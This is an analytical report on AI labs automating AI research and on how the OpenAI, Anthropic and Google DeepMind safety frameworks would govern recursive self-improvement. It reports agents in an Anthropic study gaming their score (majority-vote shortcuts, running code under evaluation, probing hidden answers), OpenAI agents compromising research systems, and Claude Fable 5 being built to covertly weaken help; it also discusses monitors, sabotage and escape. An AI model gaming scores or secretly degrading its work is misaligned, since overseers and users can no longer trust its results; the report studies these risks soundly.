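People still picked the problem, built the scoring system, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools or the weighting of the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human score. That is below 0.7, so the hints accounted for more than a quarter of the whole gap. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could organise their own work.

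Some of the agents' methods carried over to new tasks. The best scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, where the human result was about half that. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. Accuracy rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97, and the researchers suspect that they set up the trial poorly. Still, nobody has shown that the agents' discoveries would help align a model that people use.

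The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. They caught and disqualified these entries, but when they patched the system, the agents found new ways to cheat.

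Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes and stored important logs elsewhere so that no agent could delete them by accident. These precautions mainly protected the results. The student models were so small that there was little danger, so the study could not show whether Anthropic would delay a risky experiment. It did show that a lab could start one cheaply, and Anthropic published the code and data so that others could do the same.

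### The dispute over automating alignment research

Anthropic justifies this kind of work by arguing that AI already speeds up the building of new models, so safety research must speed up too or fall behind. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If agents took the well-specified problems, people could spend their time on the vaguer ones. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own programme, arguing that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

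Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, reject the plan to use AI to solve alignment in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be so capable that nobody could safely rely on it unless alignment were already solved. Supporters reply that no single system has to solve the whole problem, because modest, fairly trustworthy models could help people align slightly better ones, which could then help with the next generation.

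Other critics worry about speed. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi calls automated research "the main event" among the risks Anthropic covers. He expects it to go badly by default, and thinks it could do harm even with the AI under control, because there is a limit to how fast the world can adapt to new abilities. The April study gives this worry some support, because an agent that can form a hypothesis, train a model and improve on the result can do this for almost any goal that can be scored, including making models more capable.

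The choice of problem further increases the overlap. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods would let it train agents on tasks that are hard to grade, such as planning research projects. Success would therefore help produce better automated researchers of every kind. Alignment researchers have faced this difficulty for years. For example, training chatbots on human ratings came out of alignment work, and it also made chatbots far more useful as commercial products.

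The usual argument for automating safety research is that labs will automate the rest of AI research anyway, so refusing would only leave safety further behind. This is a good argument for a researcher who has no say over what colleagues do, but a weaker one for a lab's leaders, who decide how fast both kinds of work go.

Automation may also speed up capability research more than alignment research. Anthropic concedes that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems, and it chose weak-to-strong supervision for the study because that problem has an unusually clear score. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab needs twelve months to build its next model and twelve months to learn how to keep it safe, and does both at once. If agents make both kinds of work three times faster, each takes four months and the safety methods arrive in time. But if agents only double the speed of the safety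 work, it takes six months, and the lab spends two months with a finished model it does not know how to keep safe. Someone would have to make the lab wait those two months, and the case for automation does not include any way to do that.

Much also depends on whether people can check the agents' work. In 2022 Leike argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people could supervise research they couldn't have done themselves. The study partly supports him, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They found one method alien but could follow it. It trained the student only on the half of the examples where the teacher's label best fitted the way the student already grouped similar cases. However, they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that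 are hard to verify.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the greater danger is "slop", research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed mistakes. A lab that relied on it might go ahead with a dangerous model, believing it safe. In the April study, the researchers had an answer key, and the agents still surprised them. Most alignment problems have no answer key, because they concern how a system will behave in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

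The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a partial reply in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He suggests first automating empirical work, where experiments can show whether an idea is good, and then using the results to build better ways of checking the rest of alignment research. This seems the most promising version of the plan, and the April study is a reasonable first step in it. But working in that order takes time. A lab that believed in this approach would have to hold off on automating capability research until the checking had caught up, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that it would.

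### AlphaEvolve

By then, Google DeepMind had been using AI to speed up the training of its own models for at least a year. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Gemini models suggest changes, and the system runs and scores each new version, then includes the best ones in the prompt for the next round. Like Anthropic's agents, AlphaEvolve needs results that can be scored automatically.

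In a DeepMind white paper, Novikov and colleagues (2025) report gains that Google had already put to use. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which account for much of the computation in a neural network. The routine ran 23% faster on average, and the time needed to train Gemini fell by 1%. That speedup cuts the routine's running time by about 19%, so the routine must have taken up only around a twentieth of the original training time. Other changes freed 0.7% of the computing power across Google's data centres and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip.

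A 1% saving on a large training run is worth a lot of money, but it would not alarm anyone who fears runaway self-improvement. The effect on staff time was greater, since AlphaEvolve took days to tune such routines and engineers had needed months to do it by hand. Novikov and colleagues noted that Gemini was now helping to improve its own training, though they called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months.

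The checks described in the white paper tested whether the new code was correct and ran faster. DeepMind attached no further safety condition to using the code in Gemini's training, and it hardly needed one for gains of this size. Google's engineers could also read the code they deployed, since AlphaEvolve produces ordinary programs. For the data centres, they preferred its short scheduling rule to a neural network partly because the rule was easier to understand and debug. Being able to read the code is a real safeguard, but it depends on people having time to do so.

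Google can make AlphaEvolve more powerful by swapping in a newer Gemini model, because the search procedure is separate from the model that suggests the changes. In the white paper's tests, a stronger mix of models gave better results. In December 2025 Google began offering the system to some of its cloud customers. It would presumably have kept the system to itself if it considered it a step towards dangerous self-improvement.

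### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information noted how specific the dates were, given that companies like OpenAI had long sought an AI that can improve itself.

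OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had met the first goal is plausible by its own definition, which covers only well-defined tasks "under human direction". People often had to step in even on tasks of a few hours, so the system could not be relied on to finish an assignment of several days on its own, though human interns need help too.

OpenAI also evaluated itself. It chose and defined the goal, and used an AI classifier to judge how often the agents succeeded. There is some less formal evidence in its favour. Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would take the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Working at OpenAI may bias Brown, but he also knows what its interns do. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments reported falling attendance during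 2026, and one stopped holding them.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the system as a layer of agents around OpenAI's human staff. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that the agents produced, so their use doesn't mean that they had replaced OpenAI's researchers.

The timing is some evidence of how willing OpenAI is to slow down. OpenAI had paused part of its RL training that summer after its agents compromised its research systems, yet it still reached its goal in the month it had named. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* points out that the announcement came one day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misalignment. Meeting the goal on time doesn't show that the pause was a sham, because the models that met it may have finished training before the pause began.

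The events of the summer did not change the date of the second goal either. OpenAI now attaches conditions to its research. It wants stronger evidence that a model behaves well throughout training, and says any decision to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. It also admits that alignment may not keep pace. Yet it has published no date by which it expects to know how to run an automated researcher safely, and it has not said it will postpone the 2028 goal if it doesn't know by then. Setting a deadline for building the automated researcher, but not for learning to run it safely, gives employees a reason to rush its development.

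### Model 2

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model it called only Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful release. Anthropic had no plans to offer Model 2 to customers. This looks like restraint, and because the news came in a Risk Report, many readers may have assumed that the model was too dangerous to release.

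Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models that it trains as part of its "standard R&D process" and never intends to release. It did not say that it was withholding the model for safety reasons. The blogger thezvi speculates that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals. The first guess fits best with what Anthropic said. By Anthropic's overall index of ability, Model 2 was only about a month of normal progress ahead.

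Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was larger on Anthropic's own work. In a test using problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the underlying cause 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to Axios, Anthropic used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, which AI labs often use to train other models. Anthropic withheld Model 2 from the public but still used it for the work that carries the risk of self-improvement. The company was not slowing its development broadly either.

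Anthropic's handling of Model 2 is the closest thing in these cases to a lab delaying self-improvement work over a predicted harm. Before staff could use the model widely, the company reviewed the risks and then allowed limited use in places with better controls. Anthropic thus temporarily held back a tool that would have sped up its research, as a precaution before anything had gone wrong. But the review was much shorter than the one before a public release and relied mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model, and the restricted period ended in heavy use. Thezvi was glad to see the review but thought the most thorough one should perhaps come before internal use, since the greatest danger may lie there.

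### Fable 5 and other people's experiments

Two months earlier Anthropic had tried to slow down self-improvement research at other companies. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. In one paragraph of the 319-page documentation, Anthropic wrote that the model would, without telling the user, give weaker help with requests aimed at building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. The affected subjects included AI chip design and the systems that prepare and run large training jobs. Anthropic would weaken the answers by rewriting the user's request, altering the activity inside the network, or making small changes to the network's weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

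As a safety reason, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites a worry from the company's February Risk Report about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks to its own but who may lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that technical enforcement would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

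The protest began within hours, and some of it came from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, calling the policy "anti-science" and therefore "anti-safety". In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert described the hidden limits as the damaging part of the model's safety story. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the suspicion that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, feared that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic said the limits were narrow and should not affect the great majority of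 AI research, but users could not check this because the limits were hidden.

A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. A flagged request in its apps would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Programmers who connect to Claude directly would get a refusal with a reason. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it hid the limits so it could release the model sooner. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, while a hidden one could be narrower. It warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests.

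The change ended the deception but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop altogether. The limits probably didn't slow anyone down much, because a developer they blocked could still use Opus 4.8, an open model or a rival's product. At most, developers lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the next best tool.

Anthropic placed no such limit on itself. Before the release, its staff had extensively used Mythos 5, which has the same underlying network as Fable 5, for work that included AI research. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, made the best-known objection to this. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed the reverse of what Anthropic had done as an "easy solution" for anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement. The lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use that model for frontier AI work, while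 everyone else should be free to use it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no lab could build up a dangerous lead.

Howard would rather spread the technology as widely as possible than slow it down, but he argued that a company that claims to want a slowdown should start with its own staff. His argument is hard to answer because Anthropic's stated concern was the overall pace of AI development, and the leading lab's use of its best model probably affects that pace more than its customers' use does.

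His rule would not work quite as he says. Rivals with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, so the frontier would move whenever one of them overtook the leader. The leader could also keep working with its older models and human researchers. Stopping a lab from compounding its own lead has some value, but the rule would do this by helping competitors catch up, including any that took fewer precautions. Anthropic could fairly object that this is the risk it had described.

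But that defence holds only if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, and Anthropic made that judgment itself. Anthropic also gave up very little by imposing the limits, which affected a tiny share of its traffic, much of it presumably from people building rival models. A company can sincerely believe in a restriction that suits its interests, but such a restriction is poor evidence of what the company would give up for safety. Howard's rule would at least have required a sacrifice from the leading lab, although a lab could get around it by not releasing its best model, which would then go unranked. By August, Anthropic's staff were using such a model, Model 2, every day.

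## What the safety frameworks require when AI can do AI research

Anthropic's safety framework does not forbid internal use of a powerful model, so its staff could use Model 2 every day without breaking it. The framework requires Anthropic to assess and report the risks, and leaves the decision to executives. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a stronger commitment that such policies tend to share, which is to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready. When that ability is AI research, OpenAI still has a rule of this kind, Anthropic does not, and Google DeepMind relies on a review.

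### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. Self-improvement was previously part of a broader category for autonomous models, but OpenAI separated it in April 2025 because it feared a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track and might do severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

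OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect matches "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard, such as multi-factor authentication and giving employees no more access than their jobs need. These controls make the model harder to steal, but they put few limits on what researchers may ask it to do.

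If a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards in case the model is misaligned before deploying it widely inside the company. A model that is High only for AI research needs no such safeguards, even though its job may include training the next model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the company tentatively wishes that internal use of these models would require the safeguards too. The critic notes a possible exception, since OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a High model can also pursue a long and harmful plan without human direction, but it is unclear when OpenAI would test for this ability.

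OpenAI treats High mainly as a warning. It wrote that by the High level it would need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will require. But it did not say how much progress would be enough, or what would happen if it fell short.

OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research and gives two signs of it. The leading indicator is an agent that does the work of a research scientist at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. Half a year at the faster pace would bring six generations instead of one.

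If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement is much plainer than anything Anthropic now promises. It also applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so it could stop a self-improvement experiment.

The halt is weak because it applies only until the standard is "specified", so OpenAI can end it, or avoid it altogether, by writing the standard. OpenAI would still have to meet that standard, because another part of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The same critic complains that the framework sets no required level of assurance, so a reader can't tell whether a model with a one in a hundred chance of escaping control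 would pass.

"Further development" is vague too. It might cover only the Critical model, or every model OpenAI is building. If it covers only the Critical model, OpenAI could stop training that model and still use it to design its successor, which would defeat the purpose of the halt.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical in any category. But the update was still unfinished when OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, as its *Path to Astra* records.

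### Whether the halt would come in time

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging indicator would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before anyone had to stop. The figure depends on what OpenAI means by "several months". At five times the old pace, three years of progress takes just over seven months. If "several" meant three, fifteen months' worth would accumulate. Either is a lot of progress to allow under a rule meant to keep AI from advancing faster than its developers can oversee it.

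OpenAI could fairly reply that the leading indicator is there to trigger the halt sooner, provided it is willing to act on that indicator. But whether an AI counts as a superhuman research scientist is a matter of judgement, and executives who want to continue can always point to something that human scientists still do better. The critique proposes instead that OpenAI halt once AI can complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person two months, as measured by METR's tests and judged by an independent body. This numerical rule would leave less room for argument, though a model might pass or fail it for reasons that have little to do with research ability.

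OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group's recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI's leaders may reject them. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

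### OpenAI's recent ratings and the promised rewrite

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement at launch on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, fell below that level. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

The self-improvement rating probably made little difference to how OpenAI handles Astra, because it requires High-standard security, which the model's other ratings already required. OpenAI's duties regarding Astra's work inside the lab come from the model's skill at hacking. If OpenAI built a model that was equally good at AI research but poor at hacking and biology, the framework would require much less of the company.

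OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for Critical abilities in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has a section on the tests for High, followed by "additional informational assessments". This suggests that OpenAI was mostly testing whether the models had reached High, the warning level, and had less evidence about Critical, the level at which it must stop.

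On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. At the end of September it was still working on a framework for its new practices. The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November include no new version, and the system card of 17 November still uses the High and Critical levels. The April 2025 version therefore appears to remain in force.

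OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, suggests what may replace it. OpenAI now believes that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

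Under OpenAI's present rule, nobody has to stop a self-improvement experiment until the company concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. Requiring a safety case before each run would be a considerable improvement, because researchers would have to justify the run first, whatever the model's rating. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they aren't yet binding.

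In the meantime, OpenAI has added rules outside the framework. Since August it has required a new monitoring system for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more capable AI investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the training or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitored models need about 20% more computing power to run.

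This rule affects more of the lab's daily work than the High level does, and it makes pausing the default when people are unsure. But OpenAI described it in a blog post and could presumably drop it without amending the framework. The rule is also triggered by what a model has started to do, so it can interrupt an experiment more easily than prevent one.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's and the European Union's rules on advanced AI. It sets three tiers for loss of control, a risk that includes self-improvement. At the highest tier, a model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI may approve "continued development and internal use" when the remaining risk is acceptable. When the risk is too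 high, the only stated consequence is that OpenAI will not deploy the model. The framework covers internal use in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the halt at Critical remains the most important rule here.

### Anthropic's two routes to the threshold

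Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its automated research threshold concerns AI that can replace or dramatically speed up large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, partly because it is easier to assess there and partly because faster AI research could soon bring rapid progress in the other fields.

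A model can cross the threshold by being able to do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic counts up to five times the staff's cost as competitive, so if the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would qualify. Anthropic need not replace anyone for the threshold to be crossed. A model that could do nearly every researcher's job would not meet it, because the model must be able to replace the whole group.

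The other route depends on the speed of progress. It applies only if Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall abilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

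"Double the rate" is easy to misread, and the policy includes an example. Suppose that in a normal year, the computing power a lab uses and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple. The combined effect is the same as having 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power with the old algorithms. This growth compounds, so two normal years bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. At double the rate, the lab would make those two years' progress in one, so its yearly growth would be 81-fold, not the 18-fold that doubling 9 would give. In general, if normal growth is *g*-fold per year, the threshold is *g*²-fold.

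In this example, the extra progress would have to come from algorithms, because AI researchers can improve those but can't speed up the construction of chip factories and power stations. If computing power still grew threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the example's 81-fold gain (3 × 27 = 81). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast as usual for overall progress to go twice as fast. This helps explain why Anthropic insists that doubling its researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress.

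Anthropic narrowed this second route in July. The threshold now can't be crossed this way if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, a chip shortage might have cut yearly growth from ninefold to threefold if AI researchers had not kept it at ninefold. The AI researchers would have doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold growth would have taken two years without them. But progress would be no faster than before the shortage, so it would not meet the condition for this route.

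Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if other obstacles keep cancelling out the help from AI, progress will most likely continue at about the same pace. This reasoning makes sense for forecasting the pace of AI, but less sense for keeping AI under control. In the imagined shortage, AI would be doing a large share of the research, which would create opportunities for unnoticed mistakes or sabotage. Progress could also jump when the shortage ended. The words "observe or expect" would let Anthropic act earlier if it expected that jump.

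This was at least the third revision since Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with a lower level for a model that could fully automate entry-level research, and it revised the present definition in April and July 2026. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes may well be honest attempts to clarify the definition, but a researcher who objects to an experiment is relying on a definition that could change before the next model is ready.

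### What Anthropic must do after a crossing

The policy's table lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry at each threshold. The two differ greatly for automated research.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include the roadmap goals of logging AI development work and assessing Claude's behaviour. The company also wants its staff to become better at breaking its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. It will publish Risk Reports on this work, and at least one outside party will review them. Most of these measures would help whether or not a model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had already begun several of them.

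Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, even a group backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at around the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The developer should also show that malicious insiders could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, which means restricting what even the chief executive can do with the models. It should also show that the models have no dangerous goals, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe for some other reason. By then AI may be doing much of the safety analysis, so Anthropic wants developers to consider carefully whether the models have tampered with the evidence.

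A lab that had to meet all these conditions before continuing would probably have to stop for some time. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and in February it dropped its earlier, stricter promise. The policy doesn't require an automatic pause when a model crosses the threshold, and the only binding delays depend on what rivals are doing. In other cases Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing", so it could still decide not to.

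Crossing the threshold brings outside review, though probably too late to affect the first decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve a Risk Report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic then has a week to share the report with the outside reviewers, and it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. The public might therefore wait more than five weeks after the executives' decision to read an outside opinion. Anthropic hopes to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later.

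The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Their criticism could make a reckless decision embarrassing, but they cannot reverse it. Anthropic must arrange a review if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, its firmest rule requires a full review only if the report covers a model beyond the threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

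Another threshold in the policy may matter sooner for self-improvement experiments, because a model could meet it long before it could replace a research staff. It covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Anthropic's main example is a system used extensively inside an AI company, where it could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. For these systems, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard, which calls for a strong argument that its models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It does not guarantee that it will, because future models may learn to detect and manipulate the tests.

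The policy covers internal deployment mainly through disclosure. A Risk Report must include any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must always include any model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic finds such an increase in risk between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can start using the model in the meantime.

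The policy gives a few people a lot of discretion. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets it and judges how to apply it. Anthropic can depart from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report and still comply, as long as it records the change and reports it, usually in the next Risk Report. The two executives propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish an amended version by the day it takes effect, so staff and outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

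### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The third edition, of September 2025, sets two for machine learning research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

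DeepMind's automation level is easier to reach than Anthropic's equivalent in one way, because it requires AI to replace a team rather than an entire research staff. The acceleration level, unlike Anthropic's second route, has no numerical threshold. DeepMind could declare it crossed well before progress had doubled, or argue after a doubling that the increase had not been substantial.

When a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind conducts a safety case review before releasing it. Staff must analyze in detail how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that DeepMind was extending these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach advanced levels for machine learning research. Their reasons were that people could misuse such a model and that it might act without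 direction while helping to build and run other AI systems.

DeepMind's review requirement is the part of its framework most useful for delaying an experiment, because the review should come before the model is used. Anthropic can publish its analysis afterwards, and OpenAI's High level requires no review of misalignment. But DeepMind's review would not cover an experiment too small to count as large-scale, and the announcement gives no figure for that threshold. Someone might also argue that the review doesn't cover training runs because they are part of developing a model, not deploying it, although they can be just as dangerous.

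In April 2026 DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, to detect less extreme risks sooner. They serve roughly the same purpose as OpenAI's High level. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* describes the tracked and critical levels as covering misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. DeepMind links both levels to an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and to a review by its governance bodies. A tracked level gives staff an earlier chance to raise concerns, but Flynn and colleagues attach the safety case reviews only to critical levels, so reaching a tracked level would not necessarily delay anything.

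### The rules side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | High: equal to a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Models can replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | AI use has substantially sped up AI progress, or a model can replace any Google team that improves AI |
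| **Duty** | High: security controls. Critical: halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, then meet them | Planned safeguards, Risk Reports and outside review, with no automatic pause | Safety case review |
| **Inside the lab** | High: security controls during development. Critical: the halt applies whether or not OpenAI plans a release | Anthropic must report on riskier internal models but can use them first | Review before large-scale internal deployment at advanced levels |
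| **Who decides** | OpenAI's leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | DeepMind's governance bodies |

Anthropic's threshold comes earlier than OpenAI's, at double the normal pace of progress, but crossing it need not stop any work. OpenAI promises to stop, but one sign that its threshold has been crossed is a fivefold pace that has already lasted for months. On the scale of Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations of models and Anthropic measures overall ability. Even so, across a wide range of acceleration, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold without having to stop, and OpenAI might not yet have the evidence that would require it to stop.

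### A month of experiments without supervision

Suppose a lab wants to give its best model a large share of its chips for all of March. The model will design training experiments, run them, study the results and decide what to try next. No one will review the individual experiments, and the lab doesn't plan to release anything they produce.

If OpenAI used a model that was High for self-improvement and below High in everything else, the framework would require it to secure the model against theft, and the experiment could probably go ahead. The lagging indicator for Critical could not stop the experiment, because even if the model produced a whole new generation in the four weeks, the experiment would end before that pace had lasted the required several months. For the Critical threshold to affect the experiment, OpenAI would have to decide beforehand that the model was already a superhuman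 research scientist, or forecast that it would soon reach Critical. If OpenAI made that forecast, the framework would call for additional safeguards during development.

OpenAI would have more to do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity requires strong safeguards before OpenAI can continue. The monitoring introduced in August would run throughout the month. An alarm on the tenth day could pause the work if the teams on call couldn't show in time that it was false. OpenAI would take these precautions because the model might break into computer systems. The precautions would do little to stop the model from quietly training a successor with worse goals, unless the monitors noticed.

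At Anthropic, the month-long experiment would probably count as large-scale, fully autonomous research, so the company would have to include the model in a Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer would have to approve the work if it was a relevant development decision under the policy. If he approved it on 1 March and Anthropic concluded that day that the model posed significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the company would have to publish its analysis by 31 March, the experiment's last day. A model that had crossed the automated research threshold could do the same work on the same dates if the executives had considered a pause and decided against it.

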